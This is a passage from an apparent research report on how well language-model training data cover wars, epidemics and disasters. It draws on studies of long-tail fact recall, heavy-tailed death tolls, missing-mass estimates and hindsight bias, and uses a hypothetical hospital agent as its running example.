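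Developers can obtain news in other ways. Parmar and colleagues, for example, had a separate news collection of 94 billion tokens, almost 8 percent of their English data. Blogs and encyclopedias that discuss a newspaper's reporting also remain after the newspaper opts out. An opt-out therefore probably removes a smaller share of all text about a war than of the text written on the day of the events.

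Some developers also remove text about dangerous biology, so that a model cannot help anyone make or spread a pathogen. A paper on making a virus more transmissible and a report on how fast a virus is spreading share much of their vocabulary, so a filter based on a list of words would remove both. A classifier that judges whole pages should do better, but it still needs a cutoff, and a cautious developer will accept losing some harmless pages.

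The French data suggest how much text a filter could remove, depending on where that line falls. Laboratory and mechanistic science made up 2.7 percent of the health pages, or about 0.14 percent of all French web pages. A precise filter would remove only part of this. If a less precise one also removed all the public health pages, the loss would rise to about 1.3 percent of the corpus. That would barely change the total number of tokens, but it could remove most of the text about managing an epidemic. These figures are upper limits based on the size of the categories, and an actual filter could remove far less.

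### An estimate of the crisis share

The measurements allow a rough estimate of how much English web text is "crisis text", meaning pages mainly about a past or present war, epidemic, or natural or industrial disaster. WebOrganizer gives each page exactly one topic, so contributions from different topics can be added without double counting. The first column shows measured shares of tokens, and the next three show assumed fractions.

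| Topic | Share of tokens | Crisis fraction, low | Crisis fraction, middle | Crisis fraction, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Health | 6.5% | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| History | 2.3% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| All other topics | 83.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| **Crisis text as a share of all tokens** | | **0.8%** | **2.0%** | **5.2%** |

The middle figure for politics reflects that geopolitics is one of six subjects in the category's definition and that only some writing on geopolitics concerns war. The high figure for health is based on counting the entire French public health share as text about epidemics, so it is certainly an overestimate. History has the largest fractions because so much written history is about wars, but they are well below half because the category also includes geography, archaeology and detailed descriptions of tourist destinations. The last row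 allows for disasters filed under other categories, such as science, transportation and religion. It has the weakest basis of the four, and at the middle setting it supplies about a fifth of the total.

A 30-billion-token selection with no quality filter would hold between 250 million and 1.5 billion tokens about wars, pandemics and disasters, with a central estimate of 600 million, or 2 percent. The South Slavic news provides a partial check. If English news had the same share of articles about war and disaster, 6.7 percent, those articles would contribute 0.6 percent of all tokens, which is consistent with a total of 2 percent.

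Applying the same fractions to the filtered selections raises the middle estimate to 3.7 percent under FineWeb-Edu and 2.6 percent under DCLM-fasttext. This assumes that each filter keeps crisis pages at the same rate as other pages on the same topic, which nobody has shown. Nearly half of the FineWeb-Edu figure comes from history pages, so the apparent increase in crisis text consists largely of accounts of old crises.

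Olmo 3's corpus contains about 4.4 trillion tokens of web text. If its mixture resembled the unfiltered one, between 37 and 230 billion of those would be about crises. Even the low figure would take more than a dozen lifetimes to read full-time at the pace assumed earlier. The ample record view therefore holds for topical coverage, even under pessimistic assumptions.

The fraction for politics would be the easiest to estimate more precisely. Wettig and colleagues released their corpus with its labels, so a researcher could read 400 politics pages drawn at random, with each page's chance of selection proportional to its length. If a tenth were about war, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, much narrower than the range in the table.

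## Whether more text about an event makes a model more accurate about it

A corpus with billions of words about catastrophes may cover one earthquake in a million documents and another in only ten. Studies, mostly using trivia questions, have found that models recall a fact better when more training documents contain it, though the strongest recent models depend on repetition less than those of 2022 did. It is much less clear that more text about disasters would help a model decide what to do during one.

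### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with the number of training documents relevant to each question. They found those documents by entity linking, in which a program matches the names in a text to entries in a database. For a question about the birthplace of the poet Dante, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

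A document can mention both names without answering the question. The team read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent had some relevant information.

Even with this rough count, accuracy was strongly related to the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and over 55 percent when there were 10,000. Counting documents that mentioned only the subject of the question predicted accuracy less well. When subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy. The share of crisis text in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular detail, such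 as when a hospital lost power in an earthquake.

The questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did on the same questions when given the background text, and people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

The team also tested whether the relevant documents caused the higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered web crawl. They picked 100 questions at each level of document count, deleted all the relevant documents (about 30 percent of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions for which many documents had been deleted. The two models differed little on questions with only a few deleted documents, because the first model had already rarely answered those correctly.

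Accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend line for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵), which is still over 5,000 times the size of BLOOM. Kandpal and colleagues also expected little improvement from collecting five times as much text or using different sources. In five corpora assembled by different teams, largely the same questions had many relevant documents and the same ones had few, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Agents from different developers could therefore lack the same facts even if their training sets had no files in common.

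### What newer models recall

That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. They tested storage by having the model complete a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact. They tested recall with ordinary questions, worded in different ways and asked in both directions, for example where a band first played and which band first played there.

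GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts in the test. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first.

Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96 and 83 percent. An agent with time to reason would therefore do better on obscure disasters, at least on those with a Wikipedia article, since the study tested only facts from Wikipedia.

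Models still often get more obscure facts wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest level included the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of rarely cited computer scientists. The best models got about 22 to 28 percent of these questions right, partly by lucky guesses. Scores were low partly because Li reserved this level for questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to answer correctly. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size.

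Facts about disasters are often in dispute, and a model may have learned only one version. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for factual contradictions among pages that a common quality filter had rejected. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported two different answers. The three strongest models gave neither answer on only 2 to 3 percent of the questions, but the best of the 32 models tested gave both answers 52.4 percent of the time. On questions about news events and public information, models gave both answers an average of 22.7 percent of the time.

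Pan and colleagues found that models were more likely to recall a fact at all when more documents supported the more common answer, and more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the rarer one. If a government's death toll appears in a thousand reprints and a hospital survey's higher figure in three reports, another thousand reprints would probably not help a model recall the survey's figure. They counted documents in a public corpus, not in the models' own training data, and some of the rival answers may be mistakes.

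Counting how often a fact appears is also hard, because a search for exact wording misses the same fact in other words, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?*. They used eight models, each trained on web pages from a different year, to measure how much the probability of a question and its answer varied with the year. Other models ended up more accurate on the items whose probability varied more, by 7.3 points on average, though adjusting for difficulty reduced the lead to 1.4 points. Items that vary more are also not necessarily rarer. Still, the result gives no reason to think that models learn a subject badly just because writing about it comes and goes, as writing about disasters does.

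### Why repetition matters

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common facts repeatedly shift a model's parameters in similar ways, while a rare fact produces few shifts, which later text often overwrites. They add that post-training can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions, and that many methods of choosing the next word discard the least probable candidates, which may include the right answer.

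A model can also store only a limited amount of information. Li cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter and says that storing one year out of about 500 possible years takes 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 1.5 billion such dates if it held nothing else. The facts of any one disaster would easily fit, but the same limited capacity has to hold everything else the model learns from the corpus.

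Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, treat this competition as a knapsack problem, in which the most valuable items fill a limited space. The value of an item here is how much it reduces the model's average prediction error. Storing one bit of a fact reduces the error in proportion to *f*, the fact's frequency in the training text. Using the same capacity for general patterns in web text also reduces it, but by less and less as the model grows. If the error on web text follows C + A·M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are constants, one more unit of capacity reduces it by αA·M^(−α−1). An ideal learner would store the fact only when *f* is above a threshold:

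f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

To test this, the team invented biographies and mixed them with web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 percent of the mixture or less, but at 40 percent its accuracy jumped to about 80 percent. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. In one experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, a model learned four times as many facts when the team discarded half of the biographies, because each remaining one came up more often.

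These percentages are not comparable to the estimate that crises make up about 2 percent of web text, because the largest model in the experiments had only 6.9 billion parameters and the theory depends on how often each individual fact appears. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the threshold frequency fell roughly as M^(−1.15), where M is model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in real datasets, which mix easy and difficult material.

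Olmo 3's developers chose their data mixture by training many small models. Gu and colleagues warn that small models can be a poor guide to how a large one will perform on a subject that makes up little of the training data. A collection of emergency logs could therefore fail to improve the small models but still help the full-size one.

Models also assign the wrong probabilities to rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained one model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as a language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language. The new models gave unseen sentences too low a probability, with larger errors for rarer sentences, and tended to give garbled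 sentences too high a probability. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it.

Some sentences will always be new, however large the sample. This is an example of missing mass, which the next section explains. But the probability of a sentence is different from the probability of the event it describes. A model could assign a low probability to the exact words of a flood warning and still estimate the risk of a flood correctly.

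### A famous earthquake and a little-reported flood

The next table compares two imaginary disasters. Their document counts are invented, but the accuracy figures are those Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM on trivia questions with similar counts.

| | Famous earthquake | Little-reported flood |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the event | 200,000 | 200 |
| Documents that also give the death toll | 10,000 | 10 |
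| BLOOM's accuracy at that count | Over 55% | About 25% |
| Documents that also name the official who ordered the evacuation | 10 | 0 |
| BLOOM's accuracy at that count | About 25% | Not measured |

The earthquake's fame helps a model get its death toll right, but not the name of the official, which appears in as little text as the flood's death toll. Text about who decided what can be rare even when the event is famous.

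The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of how much a larger model could make up for the difference. On the slope that Gu and colleagues measured, a model just large enough to learn the earthquake's death toll would have to be about 400 times larger to learn the flood's, which appears in a thousandth as many documents. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a result on small models. Gemini 3 Pro would probably do much better than BLOOM on both death tolls if the flood had a Wikipedia article. A later section covers which regions' disasters get that much attention.

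Wrong answers about the flood might be hard to spot. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about obscure subjects, notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model might therefore give the death toll of a better-known flood in the same country, and someone planning relief could easily believe it.

### Looking the answer up

A model that can search for documents, a method called retrieval, does not need to have memorized the flood's death toll. Kandpal and colleagues first simulated perfect retrieval by giving models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models now did better on questions with fewer relevant documents, as people had. The team then used an ordinary keyword search to supply three Wikipedia paragraphs. This also helped most with rare facts, although the search was somewhat less likely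 to find the right paragraph for rare subjects. Retrieval therefore makes the amount of training text matter less, but rare subjects remain at some disadvantage.

A crisis can disrupt retrieval when retrieval is most useful. A power cut or a damaged cable can disconnect the model, and official websites can fail when too many people visit them at once. Even with a working connection, a search can find only what somebody has already written, so the hospital's agent would probably find the same two contradictory reports it already had.

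A hospital could prepare for a lost connection by keeping a model, probably a small one, and a library of manuals on its own computers. Li's measured slope implies that a model with 7 billion parameters would score about 32 percentage points lower on the factual questions than one with 700 billion, so it would need the library more. The library would contain procedures and accounts of earlier outbreaks, but no information about the current one.

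### From recall to decisions

Kandpal and colleagues measured only recall and left open whether frequency affects other tasks in the same way. The hospital's agent could know the death toll of every earlier epidemic and still not know whether to buy masks or gowns.

There is some evidence that models learn procedures differently from facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates which training documents most affected a model's answers. It uses influence functions, which approximate, without retraining the model, how an answer's probability would change if a document had counted for more in training. The study covers 5 million documents and two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and uses 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model.

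For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. In the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 percent of factual questions, against 7.4 percent of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The documents that influenced reasoning often showed a method, such as a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line. The same documents tended to affect many questions that used that method with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues concluded that training data probably need not cover every case if the data demonstrate procedures well.

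*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) also supports this. It compared models' outputs with the frequency of related phrases in their training data across four kinds of task. As models grew, they relied more on memorization only for factual question answering, while their outputs became more novel in translation and reasoning. Li similarly notes that newer models match the reasoning of much larger old ones in research on general benchmarks, but found no such improvement for obscure facts.

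If this holds for emergencies, a few thousand clear demonstrations of how to act on conflicting reports could help a model more than millions of further pages about old epidemics. The demonstrations would not have to be about epidemics, which fits the view that crises consist of familiar parts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) goes further and removes the subject matter altogether. It trains models on abstract data, generated by simple algorithms, before any ordinary text, and finds that what they learn from it complements the usual corpus. But *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different kinds of procedural data improve different skills, so training on one procedure may not help much with another.

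Ruis and colleagues studied only simple mathematics and only a sample of the training data. The same formula always gives the one correct value of a slope, but a supply manager has no formula for deciding how much to trust a neighboring hospital. The study also did not show that documents about one kind of problem help a model with other kinds.

Models also need repetition to learn procedures. Gu and colleagues taught small models to calculate slopes and found the same kind of threshold as for biographies. The models almost never succeeded until the examples made up a large enough share of the training mixture. A model probably needs enough examples of each skill that emergencies require, though it may not need to train on every possible emergency.

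Such examples may be scarce. Badhe and colleagues list diagnostic workflows and legal procedures among the kinds of knowledge that people seldom write down in full. They also describe a study of rare diseases in which open models missed about 60 percent of the diagnoses, even though the prompts contained the relevant signs and symptoms. Looking up those same facts would not have helped.

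## How small a sample of catastrophes history provides

Developers could add text about past catastrophes by crawling more archives, loosening their filters and repeating rare documents more often, but they can't increase the number of catastrophes that have happened. The Correlates of War dataset, the usual reference for the sizes of wars, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. One much-studied list of major epidemics has 72 entries going back to 429 BC. Even a complete record of these wars and epidemics would cover fewer than 200 events, only a handful of them on the scale people fear most.

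A single event contains many decisions, as the recordings from the Cuban missile crisis show. But decisions within one crisis share the same leaders, technology and enemy, so we can learn less about the next crisis from a thousand of them than from one decision in each of a thousand crises.

### Heavy tails

A small sample describes adult heights better than it describes the death tolls of wars, which vary far more. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 meters, was only 1.6 times as tall as the average adult, who is about 1.7 meters tall. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths, about 2,100 times the median of 7,900 for wars between states. The distribution of war deaths is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough that a few of them can make up much of the total.

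*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes an imaginary country where heights have the same average as in the United States but follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would find many tiny people in a row, then a giant who drastically changed the average height measured so far.

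In a power law, the probability density of size *x* is proportional to x^(−α), so the chance of an event larger than *x* is proportional to x^(−(α−1)). Clauset estimated α at 1.53 from the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With that value, wars above a given death toll in this range are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll.

The worst catastrophe so far is therefore a poor guide to how bad one could be. Under the same curve, a war that broke the Second World War's record would have an even chance of causing at least 3.7 times as many battle deaths, or more than 60 million. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the data, and the curve must fail at some point because the number of people is finite.

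### Wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their estimates. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths among soldiers and civilians. The deaths followed such a heavy-tailed curve that their theoretical average was infinite, which is impossible. So they transformed each death toll *Y* into

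φ(Y) = L − H ln((H − Y) / (H − L)),

where *L* is the smallest toll included and *H* is the world's population. This hardly changes the tolls of actual wars but moves the upper limit to infinity, where the standard mathematics of extremes applies. After fitting a curve, they converted the result back.

For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, adjusted to today's population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, while the average from the fitted curve was 36.9 million. The fitted average is higher because it includes disasters that are possible under the curve but have not happened yet. Because old death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random. The tail remained very heavy in more than 99 percent of the runs.

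Researchers disagree about whether the risk of war has fallen since 1945. Clauset counted 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 percent of them had a period at least as long and as peaceful. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another century to be good evidence of a change. The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war as large as the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend either. In their data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps were so irregular that sixty years without one is very weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

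*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also used the Correlates of War data but modeled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest. It found that the distribution of war sizes had probably changed, most likely in 1950 and possibly for the better. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994.

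All 95 wars are evidence about the next one if the risk has stayed the same, but if it changed around 1950, the relevant sample is closer to the 38 wars between states since 1946. A more peaceful world would leave even fewer comparable cases to learn from.

Records of small wars may partly make up for the shortage of very large ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. In most conflicts, a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very deadly, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Models without escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones. A huge war can therefore look like a small one in its first year, and records of small wars may contain decisions much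 like those made early in a huge one. However, the evidence on wars between states is limited to 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to the 72 epidemics. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They raised the average to about 7 million after allowing for the tail of rare, very deadly epidemics. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39 percent of the deaths on the list.

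Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objected that a log-normal distribution fits the same data equally well, although its tail eventually thins faster than a power law's. He also doubted that the list was complete, because it has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. A log-normal distribution is still heavy-tailed, so the dispute is about how quickly the probability falls for the very largest epidemics, and 72 cases are too few to settle it.

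In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, though only 182 had usable death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found that one heavy-tailed curve fitted the whole period. But the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 91 years at the rate of epidemics in its own time, but about once in 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019.

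Marani and colleagues estimated a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. That figure assumes a lifetime of 100 years and a death rate eight times COVID-19's actual one, to represent a pandemic without lockdowns and similar measures. At the actual death rate, they expected such a pandemic every 59 years, which implies a lifetime chance of about 82 percent. These figures are as first published; the journal later issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023).

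The fitted exponents are easier to compare as answers to one question: how much rarer is an event ten times as large?

| Data | Measure of size | Times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 3.4 |
| Conflicts of all kinds, AD 1–2015 | All deaths | 4.6 |
| The 25 deadliest epidemics since 429 BC | All deaths | 4.1 |
| The 43 deadliest on the same list | All deaths | 2.2 |
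| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per year as a share of population | 5.1 |

The third row comes from Cirillo and Taleb's curve, and the fourth from the power law that Corral fitted for comparison. Both fits used the same list, but changing the method and the cutoff nearly doubled the result.

### The chance of a new kind of emergency

The next emergency may also be of a kind that has never occurred before. The probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample so far is called the missing mass. It might seem impossible to estimate, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way during the Second World War, while working on the German Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate is

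missing mass ≈ N₁ / N,

where *N* is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

The estimate comes from removing each observation from the sample in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. It doesn't appear only if the observation was the sole example of its kind, so the share of surprises is N₁/N. If a historian has records of 100 past emergencies and 15 are the only ones of their kind, N₁/N is 15/100, and the next emergency has about a 15 percent chance of being a new kind.

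This depends heavily on what counts as a kind. The next table sorts the same 100 emergencies in four ways, with invented counts.

| How the historian defines a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| By hazard, such as epidemic or flood | 0 | 0 |
| By hazard and main problem, such as an epidemic with a shortage of protective equipment | 15 | 0.15 |
| Also by what had failed and who was out of reach | 60 | 0.60 |
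| By every recorded detail | 100 | 1.00 |

The hospital's outbreak is just another epidemic under the first definition and unprecedented under the last. Neither definition is much use to someone choosing between masks and gowns, who needs one that separates cases when the difference between them would change the right choice.

The estimate is also imprecise for small samples. With 100 independent observations, a general mathematical bound limits the error to about 0.5 in either direction at 95 percent confidence, although typical errors are much smaller.

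The method can work well with plenty of data. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a workshop record, describes a test by the engineer Alon Orlitsky and his students. They took a database of more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in about 12,000 cities and used one year's incidents to predict the next year's in cities with few or no attacks. The predictions tracked the actual numbers well. Orlitsky did not think such methods could give the probability of a nuclear war, which either happens or does not.

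Another speaker at the workshop, David Aldous, pointed out that these methods ignore structure, such as what the attacked cities have in common. For the same reason, the Good-Turing estimate counts an emergency as new even if all its parts are familiar.

It also assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. If all 100 emergencies happened before hospitals used AI agents, the historian's 0.15 does not account for a failure in which agents at several hospitals order from one supplier at once. More old cases would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Marani and colleagues' ninefold variation suggests that the rate of familiar disasters changes too.

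Missing mass measures how often kinds of event missing from the sample occur, not how much harm they do. The Black Death is one of 72 epidemics, or 1.4 percent of the list, but accounts for 39 percent of the deaths. A sample could therefore have a small missing mass and still lack the kind of event that will do most of the harm.

### Facts seen once in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity to set a minimum on how often a model makes false statements. The minimum applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from any pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. When many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all, and a model that has learned to imitate statements about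 birthdays will make them about people whose birthdays it does not know.

With 99 percent probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples *N*. *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. With a million examples, the third term lowers the minimum by about 0.12. With 100 examples, as in a historian's list of 100 emergencies, the term exceeds 6, so the formula gives no useful minimum for a set that small.

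The minimum applies to base models whose probabilities match their training text. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", an option that an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing largely because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, such as the name of the official who ordered an evacuation, and the previous section gave evidence that models often get such facts wrong when few documents contain them. It sets no minimum on how often an agent will decide badly about matters such as dividing a budget between masks and gowns, because the reasons for one choice also apply to others.

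### Rare situations and rare outputs

*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same mathematics, distinguishes the missing mass from the rate at which a trained model produces false statements. A similar distinction applies to agents, because a harmful action can be rare for two reasons.

The hospital's agent might add an extra zero to one in a million routine restocking orders, which is a rare output in a common situation. In an outbreak with conflicting reports, the agent might always trust the more recent one. That output is predictable, but the situation may arise only once in decades. More tests on routine orders could reveal the extra zero, but not how the agent treats conflicting reports.

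Recent methods mostly address rare outputs. A test of 10,000 orders has a 99 percent chance of missing an error that occurs once in a million orders, but agents that place 10 million orders will make it about ten times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, then uses the mathematics of extremes to forecast the risk from many more queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* presents a framework for generating rare outputs efficiently, estimating their probability and analyzing the error in that estimate. Developers can also search directly for inputs that cause harm, but they may find outputs too rare to matter and miss others that will occur.

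The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* depend on future queries resembling past ones. That assumption is reasonable for restocking in an ordinary month, but a catastrophe changes what people ask an agent to do. To apply the method to an outbreak, a developer would need queries typical of one and would probably have to invent many of them.

### What a usable coverage estimate would need

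To estimate how well training data cover the decisions an agent may face, a researcher would need a list of decision contexts, a weight for each, and a test of whether any training example matches it. Coverage would then be

C = Σ wₖmₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of context *k*, the weights add up to 1, and mₖ is 1 if the training data contain a match and 0 if they do not.

The choice of weights can reverse the conclusion, as these invented figures for a hospital agent show.

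| Decision context | Share of emergencies | Share of expected harm | Match in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, with working data and a supervisor available | 70% | 10% | Yes |
| Shortage, with conflicting reports | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| The same, with a dead data feed and no supervisor | 9% | 30% | No |
| The same, at every hospital in the region at once | 1% | 40% | No |

Coverage is 90 percent if contexts are weighted by frequency and 30 percent if they are weighted by expected harm. The second figure is more relevant to catastrophes but much harder to estimate, because the events with the heaviest weights have the least data.

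The list will also be incomplete. If the missing mass is 0.15, an agent trained on a good match for every listed context would still cover only 85 percent of cases by frequency. Coverage by harm can't be corrected as simply, because one unlisted event could do more damage than all the listed ones together.

Deciding what counts as a match may be the hardest part. Coverage will look excellent if any two epidemics match, and it will be zero if every detail has to agree. A better rule would match two contexts when a competent person would make the same choice in both for the same reasons. Independent judges could apply this rule to a sample of pairs and report how often they agreed. If they disagreed on a third of the pairs, the coverage figure would be too uncertain to show whether the agent was ready for an outbreak.

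## Accounts written afterwards and decisions made at the time

A person or model comparing a new decision with an old one needs information about how the old one looked to the people who made it. But most writing about wars, epidemics and disasters is by people who already know how the event ended, and this affects what they leave out and what they add.

### What hindsight removes and adds

False alarms are probably the most damaging omission from accounts written afterwards. In an invented example, a health office receives 200 reports of unusual illness in a year, and two turn out to be the start of serious outbreaks. Nurses fell ill early in both outbreaks, but also in 18 of the harmless cases. Historians will describe the sick nurses as a warning sign that officials missed. Yet only two of the 20 cases with sick nurses were serious outbreaks, so an official who sees the same sign next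 year faces a 10 percent chance of one.

A reader of the histories learns that the sign appears in every outbreak, but the official needs to know how often the sign leads to one. Ten more books about the same two outbreaks would not help, because the 18 harmless cases are recorded only in the office's files.

Later accounts also tend to leave out options that people considered and dropped. An inquiry into the hospital's shortage would examine the order the agent placed, but perhaps not the distant supplier it rejected after ten minutes. An author who arranges a book by subject loses the sequence in which information arrived. A chapter on transmission might put the first report of airborne spread next to the laboratory results that confirmed it three weeks later, although the decision was hard because those results were not yet available.

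A later account adds an ending and an explanation of how events led to it. Even a correct explanation may mislead readers about how clear things were at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short description of an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group read only the description, and each of the others also read that a particular outcome had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

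Students who had read no ending gave the British about a one in three chance of winning. Those who had read that the British won put the chance at well over half. False endings had a similar effect, and the ending also changed which facts in the description students considered relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome as too likely. Historians and journalists presumably share this bias, so a model trained on their work will learn some judgments distorted by hindsight.

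### Records made at the time

Some documents do record a crisis as it unfolds. A dispatcher's log shows when each message arrived, though seldom why anyone acted on it. A situation report, the regular summary an agency issues during an emergency, shows what officials believed that day, including their mistakes. Recorded deliberations are the richest of these records because they contain the arguments. The tapes of the Cuban missile crisis preserve the case for an air strike that many of President Kennedy's advisers favored at first but he never ordered.

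No one seems to have published a count of such records in any pretraining corpus. The nearest categories in Wettig and colleagues' data are audio transcripts and organizational news, and both include much material unrelated to emergencies. Even famous records are tiny compared with a corpus. The deliberations of Kennedy's advisers come to roughly 350,000 tokens, so one copy would be about one 17-millionth of Olmo 3's corpus.

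News is the only kind of writing from the time that corpora certainly contain in large amounts, but journalists also select what to report. In *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand*, Soufan (2026) compared English-language news about Lebanon in March 2026, during the fighting there, with Google searches made inside the country. He collected 11,623 articles, kept the 2,428 that were mainly about Lebanon, and had a language model sort their headlines into four subjects. About a fifth of the headlines fitted none of the four, and he left these out of the percentages.

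| Subject | Share of news | Search topic used | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 94.9% | Hezbollah | 36.9% |
| Living conditions | 3.5% | Rent | 25.8% |
| Economy | 0.4% | Lira | 24.6% |
| Emigration | 1.2% | Passport | 12.7% |

Only seven articles in a month were about the economy. A family in Beirut deciding whether to leave would have needed to know about rents, the exchange rate and passports, but a model trained on that month's English-language news would have learned mostly about military events.

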